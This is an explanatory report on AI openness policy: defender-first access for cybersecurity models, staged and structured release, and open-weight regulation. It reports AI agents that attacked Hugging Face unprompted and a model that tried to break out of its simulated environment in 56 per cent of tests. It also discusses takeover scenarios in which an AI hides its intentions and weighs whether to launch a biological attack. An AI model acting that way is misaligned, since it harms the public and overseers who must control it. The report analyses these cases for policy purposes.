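In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases in 2030, then activates them with a chemical spray. Buterin replied that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though scientists in it cure cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters and virus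 sensors in buildings.

He estimates that better air would cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection threefold and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. The three measures would reduce that to 0.83, so the outbreak would shrink. But this requires the measures to cover nearly everyone. If they reached only the settings where 80 per cent of transmission occurs, each measles case would still cause 3.7 others, though a disease that normally spreads to 2.5 people would die out.

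Buterin hopes to deter a superintelligence from launching a biological attack by making its success uncertain. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war. Suppose an AI would gain 1 from a successful attack and lose 9 from a failed one. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 90 per cent, so even imperfect defences could deter it. But an AI that could improve its odds by waiting might do so, and one that expected people to shut it down would have less to lose by attacking.

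His reply also depends on three conditions:

- Local authorities that the AI does not control run physical security.
- The AI cannot hack all of their defences at once.
- It does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody tries to resist.

To meet the third condition, he would give people, starting with politicians and officials, an AI that runs locally, is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation.

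All of this assumes that the defenders' AI is not far behind the attacker's. In 2023, Buterin doubted that a balance among superintelligent systems would last, because the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead very quickly. He also thought that people using ordinary tools could not hold their own against a superintelligence, and suggested that they might eventually have to merge with AI through brain implants. By 2025, he thought policy could influence the size of the leader's advantage. He therefore supports spreading AI to keep others close behind, but he also wants a treaty on the most advanced hardware and rejects the idea that speeding up frontier AI is good just because the result is open source.

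## Giving defenders access first

Most defences take time to build, and attackers may have capable AI before the defences are ready. A developer can gain time by letting defenders use a new capability before everyone else, or by giving them a fuller version of it. This approach, called differential access, needs a gatekeeper, which d/acc tries to avoid. Supporters of differential access accept a gatekeeper because they expect the tightest limits to be temporary.

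### How it works

In cybersecurity, the procedure has five steps:

1. The developer tests the model and decides which capability to hold back, such as finding unknown flaws in software.
2. It chooses defenders who could use that capability well and verifies who they are.
3. It gives them a version of the model that refuses less or has extra training in security work.
4. The defenders look for flaws in the software they are responsible for and repair them.
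5. The developer widens access as the repairs reach users and its safeguards improve.

The researchers who coined the term in 2025 distinguish three approaches and recommend stricter ones for models that are better at hacking. They have since discussed the newest programmes in Lawfare.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets the capability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, including those that open models already have | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Early access and subsidies for start-ups that protect power or water systems |
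| Manage access | Medium- and higher-risk capabilities | Verified defenders, in tiers | Security researchers can write test attacks while the developer monitors them |
| Deny by default | Capabilities that would let a small criminal group attack like a state | A select few | The model's operator runs simulated attacks for other organisations and keeps the model to itself |

Under this proposal, defenders would be judged by how safely they can use the model and how many people depend on them. Companies that make operating systems do well on both measures, and one fix from them protects every customer who installs it. A school or a small water company may need help more, but it often has nobody who could use the model, and a thief could easily steal its password. Such organisations would get help indirectly, through software suppliers and security firms.

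They also warn against holding back too much. If a foreign state develops or steals a similar capability, defenders who have never used one will be badly prepared.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

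Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations, in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) bases admission on whether a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. R Street Institute reports that Anthropic paused the rollout after the government's June order.

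In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic's update gives no total for the flaws the partners repaired. The partners initially had to keep their findings confidential, but Anthropic later let them publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

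Much more is public about the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The fourth row includes 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without having the outside firms check them. Maintainers had repaired only about 12 per cent of everything reported to them.

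Even that may be too high. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck had noticed a similar gap in September, when Anthropic claimed 421 repairs and the ledger showed 202. Since then, Anthropic's total has risen by 208 and the ledger's by 15, so the ledger may be out of date. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's total, and Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already objected to Anthropic's asking people to trust data it would not release.

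The main bottleneck is the time people need to review and repair flaws. Between 8 October and 2 November, Claude's list of suspected flaws grew by several thousand, while outside firms reviewed only a few hundred. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write repairs. Unchecked reports also give maintainers more to sort through. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

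Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. They did better than the open-source projects, and Anthropic attributes the difference largely to those projects' reliance on volunteers. Access to the strongest model therefore seems to matter less than having staff who can fix the flaws it finds.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

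OpenAI admits more people than Anthropic and gives them different levels of access. Its first scheme, announced on 5 February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, offered individuals an automated identity check and gave a few organisations more permissive models. OpenAI later expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The next specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to a smaller group that had to pass stronger checks, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* explains.

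In one of OpenAI's examples, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack on a known flaw in React, a tool for building websites, and offered to write a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 built a vulnerable test server and the code to attack it.

In August, after defenders complained of high refusal rates, OpenAI split access through its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the usual cyber filters, for work such as examining malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds models trained for hacking research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

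| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue barely helps with these requests, because the model itself still refuses them after OpenAI removes the filters. To join either tier, users must verify their identity, sign legal statements and accept monitoring. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in.

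OpenAI set tighter limits for GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means the model can find unknown flaws and build attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned a general release but initially limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers, described by Fortune (2026) as a handful of partners, with Daybreak Blue users to follow.

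The public version of Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past its refusals, although OpenAI also uses separate filters. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned these protections might also block legitimate work.

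In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and built attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to the same article, OpenAI reported the flaws and the software's owners repaired them. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. OpenAI also prepared the repairs, which relieves maintainers of much of the work that overwhelmed them under Glasswing, though they still have to check them.

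### How much a head start is worth

Suppose that repairs arrive at a steady rate and take T days on average. The share finished after t days is:

1 − e^(−t/T)

If T is 60 days, defenders finish 39 per cent of the repairs within 30 days and 86 per cent within 120. Out of 1,000 flaws, about 135 would still be open after 120 days, and an attacker may need only one of them.

Estimates of how long it takes to fix flaws differ widely. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to repair. Poireault's magazine, citing Moody's, reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. The longer figure probably includes the time organisations take to install repairs. The table uses both figures, and its last two columns match the four- to seven-month lag of open models.

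| Average time to repair | Done after 30 days | Done after 120 days | Done after 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 60 days | 39% | 86% | 97% |
| 90 days | 28% | 74% | 90% |
| 14 days to write, then 90 to install | 17% | 69% | 89% |

The first row is much too optimistic because its average includes only flaws that have been repaired. When Anthropic gave the two-week figure, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, though many of those reports were recent.

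The last two rows show that AI helps little if it only writes repairs faster. Even if it wrote them instantly, the share of flaws closed after 120 days would rise only from 69 to 74 per cent. Defenders would gain more by installing updates sooner. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written repairs before its engineers finish testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Those customers get repairs sooner but risk installing a faulty one.

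These periods start only when somebody tells the maintainer about the flaw. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen several cases in which AI found a flaw and another researcher then discovered it independently. Attackers could also discover a flaw while it waits for review. But most flaws are never exploited. Of roughly 95,000 that researchers catalogued in 2026 up to mid-November, only about 200 appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws. Defenders could get most of the benefit from a short head start if they could predict which flaws attackers would use.

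### Who is left out

Small open-source projects often receive reports from these programmes without getting access to the strongest models. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request checks of their own code, which gives them some control over the flow of reports. But a volunteer with a list of 50 possible flaws still needs time to investigate them, which model access alone doesn't provide.

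Independent researchers can apply to OpenAI as individuals, but many can't get the most capable versions. Some told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. The completion rates in OpenAI's test support that complaint for advanced work.

Some foreign governments have more access than others. The foreign bodies named in OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* are NATO, the European Union's cyber agency, the French, German and Polish cyber agencies, and a Ukrainian ministry. Poland's team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in router software, and the manufacturer fixed them.

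Poorer countries benefit when someone repairs software that everyone uses. Anthropic's scans also found a serious flaw in DHIS2, a health records system that many of these countries rely on. But a ministry that runs its own tax software needs access or outside help to find the flaws in it, and people to repair them. According to the Lawfare article, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. OpenAI now offers defenders $1 billion in credits on its *Daybreak* page, which would pay for the model but not necessarily for staff.

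### Who chooses the defenders

Under both companies' schemes, a private firm decides which organisations get protection first. It can favour its own customers, and organisations it rejects may have nowhere to appeal. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt consider the companies' programmes useful but limited in scope, and want the federal government to lead a larger one. An article in War on the Rocks says the administration should decide who gets full-strength tools, record how they use them, and admit organisations quickly during a major attack. Emergency admission would have helped Hugging Face in July.

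A government list could include a water company that no AI developer wanted as a customer. It could also leave out foreign defenders, as the June list of approved Mythos users did. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that the discussion should happen in public rather than only between companies and the executive branch.

Large companies also gain commercially from early access. Glasswing's first partners included the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could use Mythos Preview while smaller competitors could not. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The best argument for giving large suppliers early access is that their repairs protect many other people, as Mozilla's protected everyone who updated Firefox. That justifies letting suppliers use a model to repair their own products, but not to develop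 new products that competitors can't match.

Storing the results gives the developer another kind of power. Anthropic has a list of tens of thousands of suspected flaws that it hasn't reported, and even if only a fraction are real, they would be valuable to an intelligence service. A government that compelled Anthropic to hand over the list could use it for attacks.

### When the gate fails

An approved defender may have a dishonest employee, or a thief may steal its login. If 200 organisations each had a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of letting an attacker use their account, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 63 per cent. Admitting thousands of users makes such misuse harder to prevent. But a stolen account is much less damaging than stolen model weights, because the developer can close the account as soon as someone notices the theft.

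Defence is also hard to distinguish from attack when the customer is a military alliance. OpenAI supported a NATO-linked exercise in which participants built AI agents for cyber operations. NATO could use such skills to defend its networks or to attack an opponent, and monitoring can't establish which uses are legitimate.

Screening users doesn't prevent every failure either. Anthropic's biological filters were off for about 50,000 contractors by mistake, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions from a malicious customer. When OpenAI later simulated the conditions of that attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may behave differently outside a simulation.

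### When other developers catch up

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Supporters of differential access don't need it to last longer, because a repaired flaw stays repaired when attackers get a better model. But new software will need either a new head start or tools good enough to catch its flaws before release.

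The R Street Institute argues that finding and fixing flaws is a better strategy than limiting access to leading tools. Limits can help if they give defenders time to make repairs, but they are counterproductive if they stop defenders from doing that work.

Even after a successful head start, people who haven't installed a patch are exposed once it is released. Help Net Security reports that Google found at least one criminal or hostile operation that uses AI to turn newly released patches into working attacks without human help. The more flaws defenders fix, the more updates everyone else has to install quickly. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security patches in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025.

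Developers can also widen access by making their safeguards more precise. Anthropic says that in early tests Claude Fable 5.2, from November, blocked 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor without weakening protection (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If independent tests confirm this, more defenders could do their work without joining a special programme.

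### Could it work for biology?

A developer could do the same in biology by giving vaccine makers, health agencies and DNA suppliers a model that refuses fewer questions about viruses, and keeping the safer version for everyone else. But a head start of a few months would achieve much less. If a defence took five years on average to develop and deploy, and defences arrived at a steady rate, only 11 per cent would be ready after seven months.

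Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the best case for giving defenders access first. Suppliers could use the model to look for dangerous sequences that their software misses, then update the software before others got the model. This resembles repairing a program, and it could protect people without a new vaccine for every virus. It would work only if nearly all suppliers took part, since an attacker could order from one that didn't.

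Choosing the defenders is harder in biology because qualified scientists have the equipment and practical skill that most would-be attackers lack. Relatively few laboratories are qualified, and many already have safety officers who could vouch for staff. Screening may make an attack less likely, but an attack by one of these scientists would be far more likely to succeed. A supervised service that examines one proposed experiment at a time would be safer than giving them an unrestricted model.

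Slow defences also mean that a restriction on AI's biological abilities has to last for years to be useful. During that time, a few companies and approved laboratories would have knowledge that others lacked, and independent scientists would struggle to check their work. A developer could shorten the wait for everyone else by using the head start to improve DNA screening, then releasing the abilities that attackers could no longer use to evade it.

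## Staged release, structured access and tiered openness

A developer can compromise between publishing a model's weights immediately and keeping them private forever. It can publish in stages, let people use the model without giving them the weights, or publish only what seems safe after testing. Programmes that give defenders access first are one such compromise. The others cover access for everyone else, and most of them leave someone in charge of later decisions about access.

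### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

In a staged release, a developer publishes a weaker version of a model, watches for harm, and then decides whether to publish a stronger one. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, the language model it had initially held back. It had trained the model in four sizes:

| Date in 2019 | Number of weights in the version published |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
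| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between steps, OpenAI shared the larger versions with research partners and looked for signs of misuse. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of any. It also reported that when Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72. Another team had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

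That last finding is weak evidence, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the copies they downloaded. The delay was also shorter than OpenAI's schedule suggests. In late August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-weight version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

A developer cannot undo a step in a staged release, so watching for harm can only improve the decision about the next step. This monitoring helps most if danger grows gradually with model size. If a dangerous ability appears only in the largest version, experience with the smaller ones gives no warning. Staged release does little to concentrate power, provided the developer eventually releases the full model. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, but in 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, only through its own service.

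### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats a model's weights as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. It argues that developers should keep the information to themselves and let people use the tool only in certain ways. Its main early example is GPT-3.

He doubts that a developer can get the same result by publishing only part of a model. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies, by leaving out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it.

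Structured access needs two sets of controls. *Use controls* determine who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model used to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who plan to use the model that way. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting round those limits by retraining the model or building their own copy.

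| What a user can do | What a user cannot do |
|---|---|
| Send requests and, with approval, build products on the service | Download the weights |
| Train the model further through the developer's interface | Retrain it to remove the limits |
| Study its answers | Keep using it after the developer closes the account |

Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* proposes giving outside researchers more access than this. They could send in code to analyse the model's internals and receive only the results, or examine versions saved at earlier stages of training. Such access might help auditors look for hidden loyalties without adding places from which someone could steal the weights.

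Unlike staged release, structured access lets a developer reverse a decision to release a model. People often can't tell what a technology will do until it is too widespread to control, but a developer that hosts its model can still withdraw it or remove one of its abilities. The protection is incomplete, because people trick models into answering forbidden requests and rivals use a model's answers to train their own models to imitate it.

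The developer controls the interface, so structured access concentrates power unless someone else makes the rules. Shevlane suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses to allow, or governments could regulate the decision. Either would limit a company's ability to favour its friends. But the model would still run on the company's servers, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that government involvement can make customers' access less secure.

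### Six degrees of release

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, put these options on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The scale's six levels are fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website, access through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. As release becomes more open, outsiders can examine and adapt more of the system, but the developer can do less to control the risks.

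The scale is useful mainly because it separates choices that people often group together. A downloadable model released without its training data is harder to scrutinize than a fully open one, but an attacker can misuse either.

A model's place on the scale doesn't show how many people can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which makes parts of a system available, from access, which also depends on whether people have the equipment and skill to use them. Kimi K3 is downloadable, but most people can use it only through a hosting company. An easy-to-use website for a closed model may reach far more people, including more potential attackers, than the published weights of a huge model.

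### Tying openness to tested danger

Staged release sets a timetable for releasing a model, and structured access sets how users reach it. Under tiered openness, the developer decides how much access to give based on how dangerous the model is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks. More dangerous models would stay restricted or private.

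Advocates of tiered openness want to keep governments from applying one rule to very different models. Among the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. A rule strict enough for the largest could needlessly burden a developer whose model runs on a phone.

A middle tier could let approved people use a model for high-stakes work. Özcan and colleagues compare this to restricted medical databases, but say it would need careful new design for AI. Letting approved people download the model would be a poor design. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. Structured access would avoid this by keeping the weights with the developer.

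Tiers also need a common standard, which did not exist in 2025. Without one, the unilateralist's curse still applies because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI have since drawn up a possible standard, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework would assess a model's abilities together with the likely attackers, the setting in which people will use the model and how well society can withstand an attack. It also calls for stricter limits on open models than on closed ones, because open release is permanent.

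Suppose a closed service's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempted misuse. If the developer published the weights and the number of attempts stayed the same, 20 times as many would get through. To keep harm at the same level, the developer would have to set a limit 20 times stricter for open release.

Tse and colleagues count the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights, so their framework doesn't treat keeping weights closed as the safe default. But tiers can't spread the most dangerous capabilities without defeating their purpose, so they spread weaker models widely and leave the strongest with a few developers. They also give power to whoever sets the tests. This arrangement is easier to justify if an independent body runs the tests than if a company tests its own model.

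### Opening some components and not others

Weights are only one part of an AI system. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides the system into eight parts: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open, so a government could require openness where it helps the public and allow secrecy elsewhere.

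A developer could, for instance, publish its system prompts and incident records while keeping the weights private. Outsiders could then check whether the company had told its model to favour a politician, and attackers would gain little. A public data centre would give universities more independence than another set of free weights they can't afford to run. It is harder to decide whether to release training data, because auditors need it to look for deliberate manipulation, but it may include dangerous biological information.

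This approach can do a lot to counter concentrated power without releasing model weights, but somebody still has to decide whether to release them.

### Sharing benefits and control without the weights

Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, ask what people hope to gain from open release and whether they could get it in another way. They conclude, in a passage that CSET quotes, that for some highly capable models the risks of open release may be extreme enough "to outweigh the benefits". They suggest different substitutes for different benefits:

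- To get outside scrutiny, developers could give vetted researchers deeper access, commission independent audits and pay people who find flaws.
- To speed up useful research, they could fund work on safety and on beneficial applications.
- To spread control and profits, they could let representative groups of the public help set a model's rules, and share the income more widely.

The proposals for scrutiny are the most convincing, because a researcher who can examine a model thoroughly doesn't need to own it. The proposals for control and profits depend on a company keeping its promises. The company can stop consulting the public or change how it shares its income, but it can't take back weights it has published.

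The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests a way to make a promise to release models more credible. AI companies have asked Congress to exempt them from parts of antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, the institute would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. A company that stopped publishing could lose its exemption. But the exemption would also let the largest developers work together more closely, which could increase their power over everyone else.

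### The compromises compared

| Compromise | Effect on misuse | Effect on concentration | Who decides | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Delays it and leaves time to look for harm | Small, if the developer finishes the release | The developer | Only for steps not yet taken |
| Structured access | Allows screening, monitoring and bans | High, unless outsiders set binding rules | The developer, or a regulator | Yes |
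| Defender-first access | Reduces it if repairs arrive in time | Favours the chosen organisations for a while | The developer, sometimes with a government | Yes, while the weights stay private |
| Tiered openness | Keeps weights private if a model fails its tests | Spreads weaker models but not the strongest | Whoever sets and runs the tests | A private model can be opened, but not the reverse |
| Opening selected components | Depends mostly on the weights | Lower if outsiders get records or computing power | The holder of each component, or the law | Access can end, but publication is permanent |
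| Sharing control and profits | Little direct effect | Lower if the commitments are binding | The developer with public representatives | Yes |
| Scheduled open release | Adds some risk if the evaluation misses a danger | Reduces dependence on suppliers but helps large developers cooperate | Congress and independent evaluators | The schedule can end, but the weights stay public |

A "yes" in the last column means that someone can correct a mistake, which is why people who fear misuse want it. But that person could also cut off a critic, so people who fear concentrated power have reason to worry. A compromise can ease this conflict by limiting who may withdraw access and for what reasons.

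### American law

In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open weights for evidence of danger but not to restrict them yet. President Biden had called for the report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up the voluntary scheme for showing the government new models before release. According to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026), officials use classified tests to decide which models qualify, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The government also monitors open models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* quotes government evaluators as calling GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at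 its release.

Export law has tended to favour publication. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some advanced models, but not weights that developers had published. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave other countries a reason to turn to open models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. Officials might use a letter like the one to Anthropic to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, but no court has ruled on whether they can.

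### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the government clearer power to stop a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes most of the bills below, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the second. The last column is an inference from what each bill would require.

| Proposal | Main power or duty | What it could do about open weights |
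|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" | Stop a release, but not copies already downloaded |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request | The same, if officials could prove the danger beforehand |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers would have to be able to shut down their systems | Possibly prevent open release, since nobody can shut down every copy |
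| SAFE AI Act | The government would test models and prohibit software that bypasses safety controls | Restrict the tools that remove refusals |

Anthropic's draft protects developers the most. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Officials would also have to persuade a judge, which resolves much of what Anthropic objected to in June. The draft suits closed models better than open ones, because a judge can halt a hosted model when the danger becomes near-term, but an open model's weights may have been public for a year by then.

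The FRONTIER Act would also require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

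Other lawmakers support legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take. States have moved faster, and Illinois has passed a law that requires yearly independent audits of frontier models.

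### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its rules. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers who publish the weights and other basic information under a free and open-source licence don't have to, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

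The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, even if its weights are open. The threshold is already out of date, because DeepSeek-V3 needed only about a third of that amount to outperform GPT-4. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk without waiting for a new threshold.

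China may soon have more control over open releases than either. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed adding 40 technologies, some of them in AI, to its export-control list, with exports of 14 banned and the other 26 requiring a licence. While officials consider comments on the draft, exporters must register before they sell or license any of these technologies abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says it is less clear what counts as an export for an AI model than for a physical product. If publishing weights counts as an export, the Chinese government could delay the release of most of the world's leading open models.

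### What controls or a ban could reach

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. There are at least three places where a government could apply them:

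- *Before publication*, it can order a developer in its own country to keep the weights private. It has no such authority over a foreign one.
- *At hosting companies*, it can order websites to remove a model and cloud services to stop running it. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 would lose access, but a well-funded group with a saved copy and its own chips would not.
- *At the chips*, it can limit who gets the computing power to train or run large models. The Commerce Department tightened these controls on 16 November, including for some foreign data centres that customers use remotely (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). Small models need too little computing power for this to matter.

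A ban imposed after a model is published would therefore mostly take it away from people who obey the law. Export controls would also end open access while doing little about misuse at home, according to an article in Just Security, because developers would have to check who was downloading their models. According to another article there, shutting down American open-weight development would probably just move users to Chinese models.

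None of this shows that open models should be exempt from safety rules. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but would still require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Any licence for publishing weights would need to survive a challenge in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free speech protections into such a scheme, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

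### Waiting for a first, limited harm

Another option is to restrict open weights only after they cause some harm. Scott Alexander argues for this in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He expects that open weights will eventually prove unsustainable, but he thinks governments are much more willing to react to a disaster than to prepare for one, so campaigning for an early ban would fail and waste political influence. He thinks early action is worthwhile only if the first harm would come too late to serve as a warning.

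He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking doesn't meet it, because although criminals might use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, he is sure that governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks are harder to classify. Alexander notes that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective, so the first sign might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic and ban everything at that point. Waiting also gives defenders a chance to show that open weights are safe, and he thinks they should be allowed to try because open weights might make people more independent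 of large companies.

Alexander himself gives what he considers the strongest counterargument: biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt one during the period when it would serve as a warning. Suppose that attempts happen at random, on average *a* times a year, and that this period lasts T years. The chance of no attempt, and therefore no warning, is:

e^(−aT)

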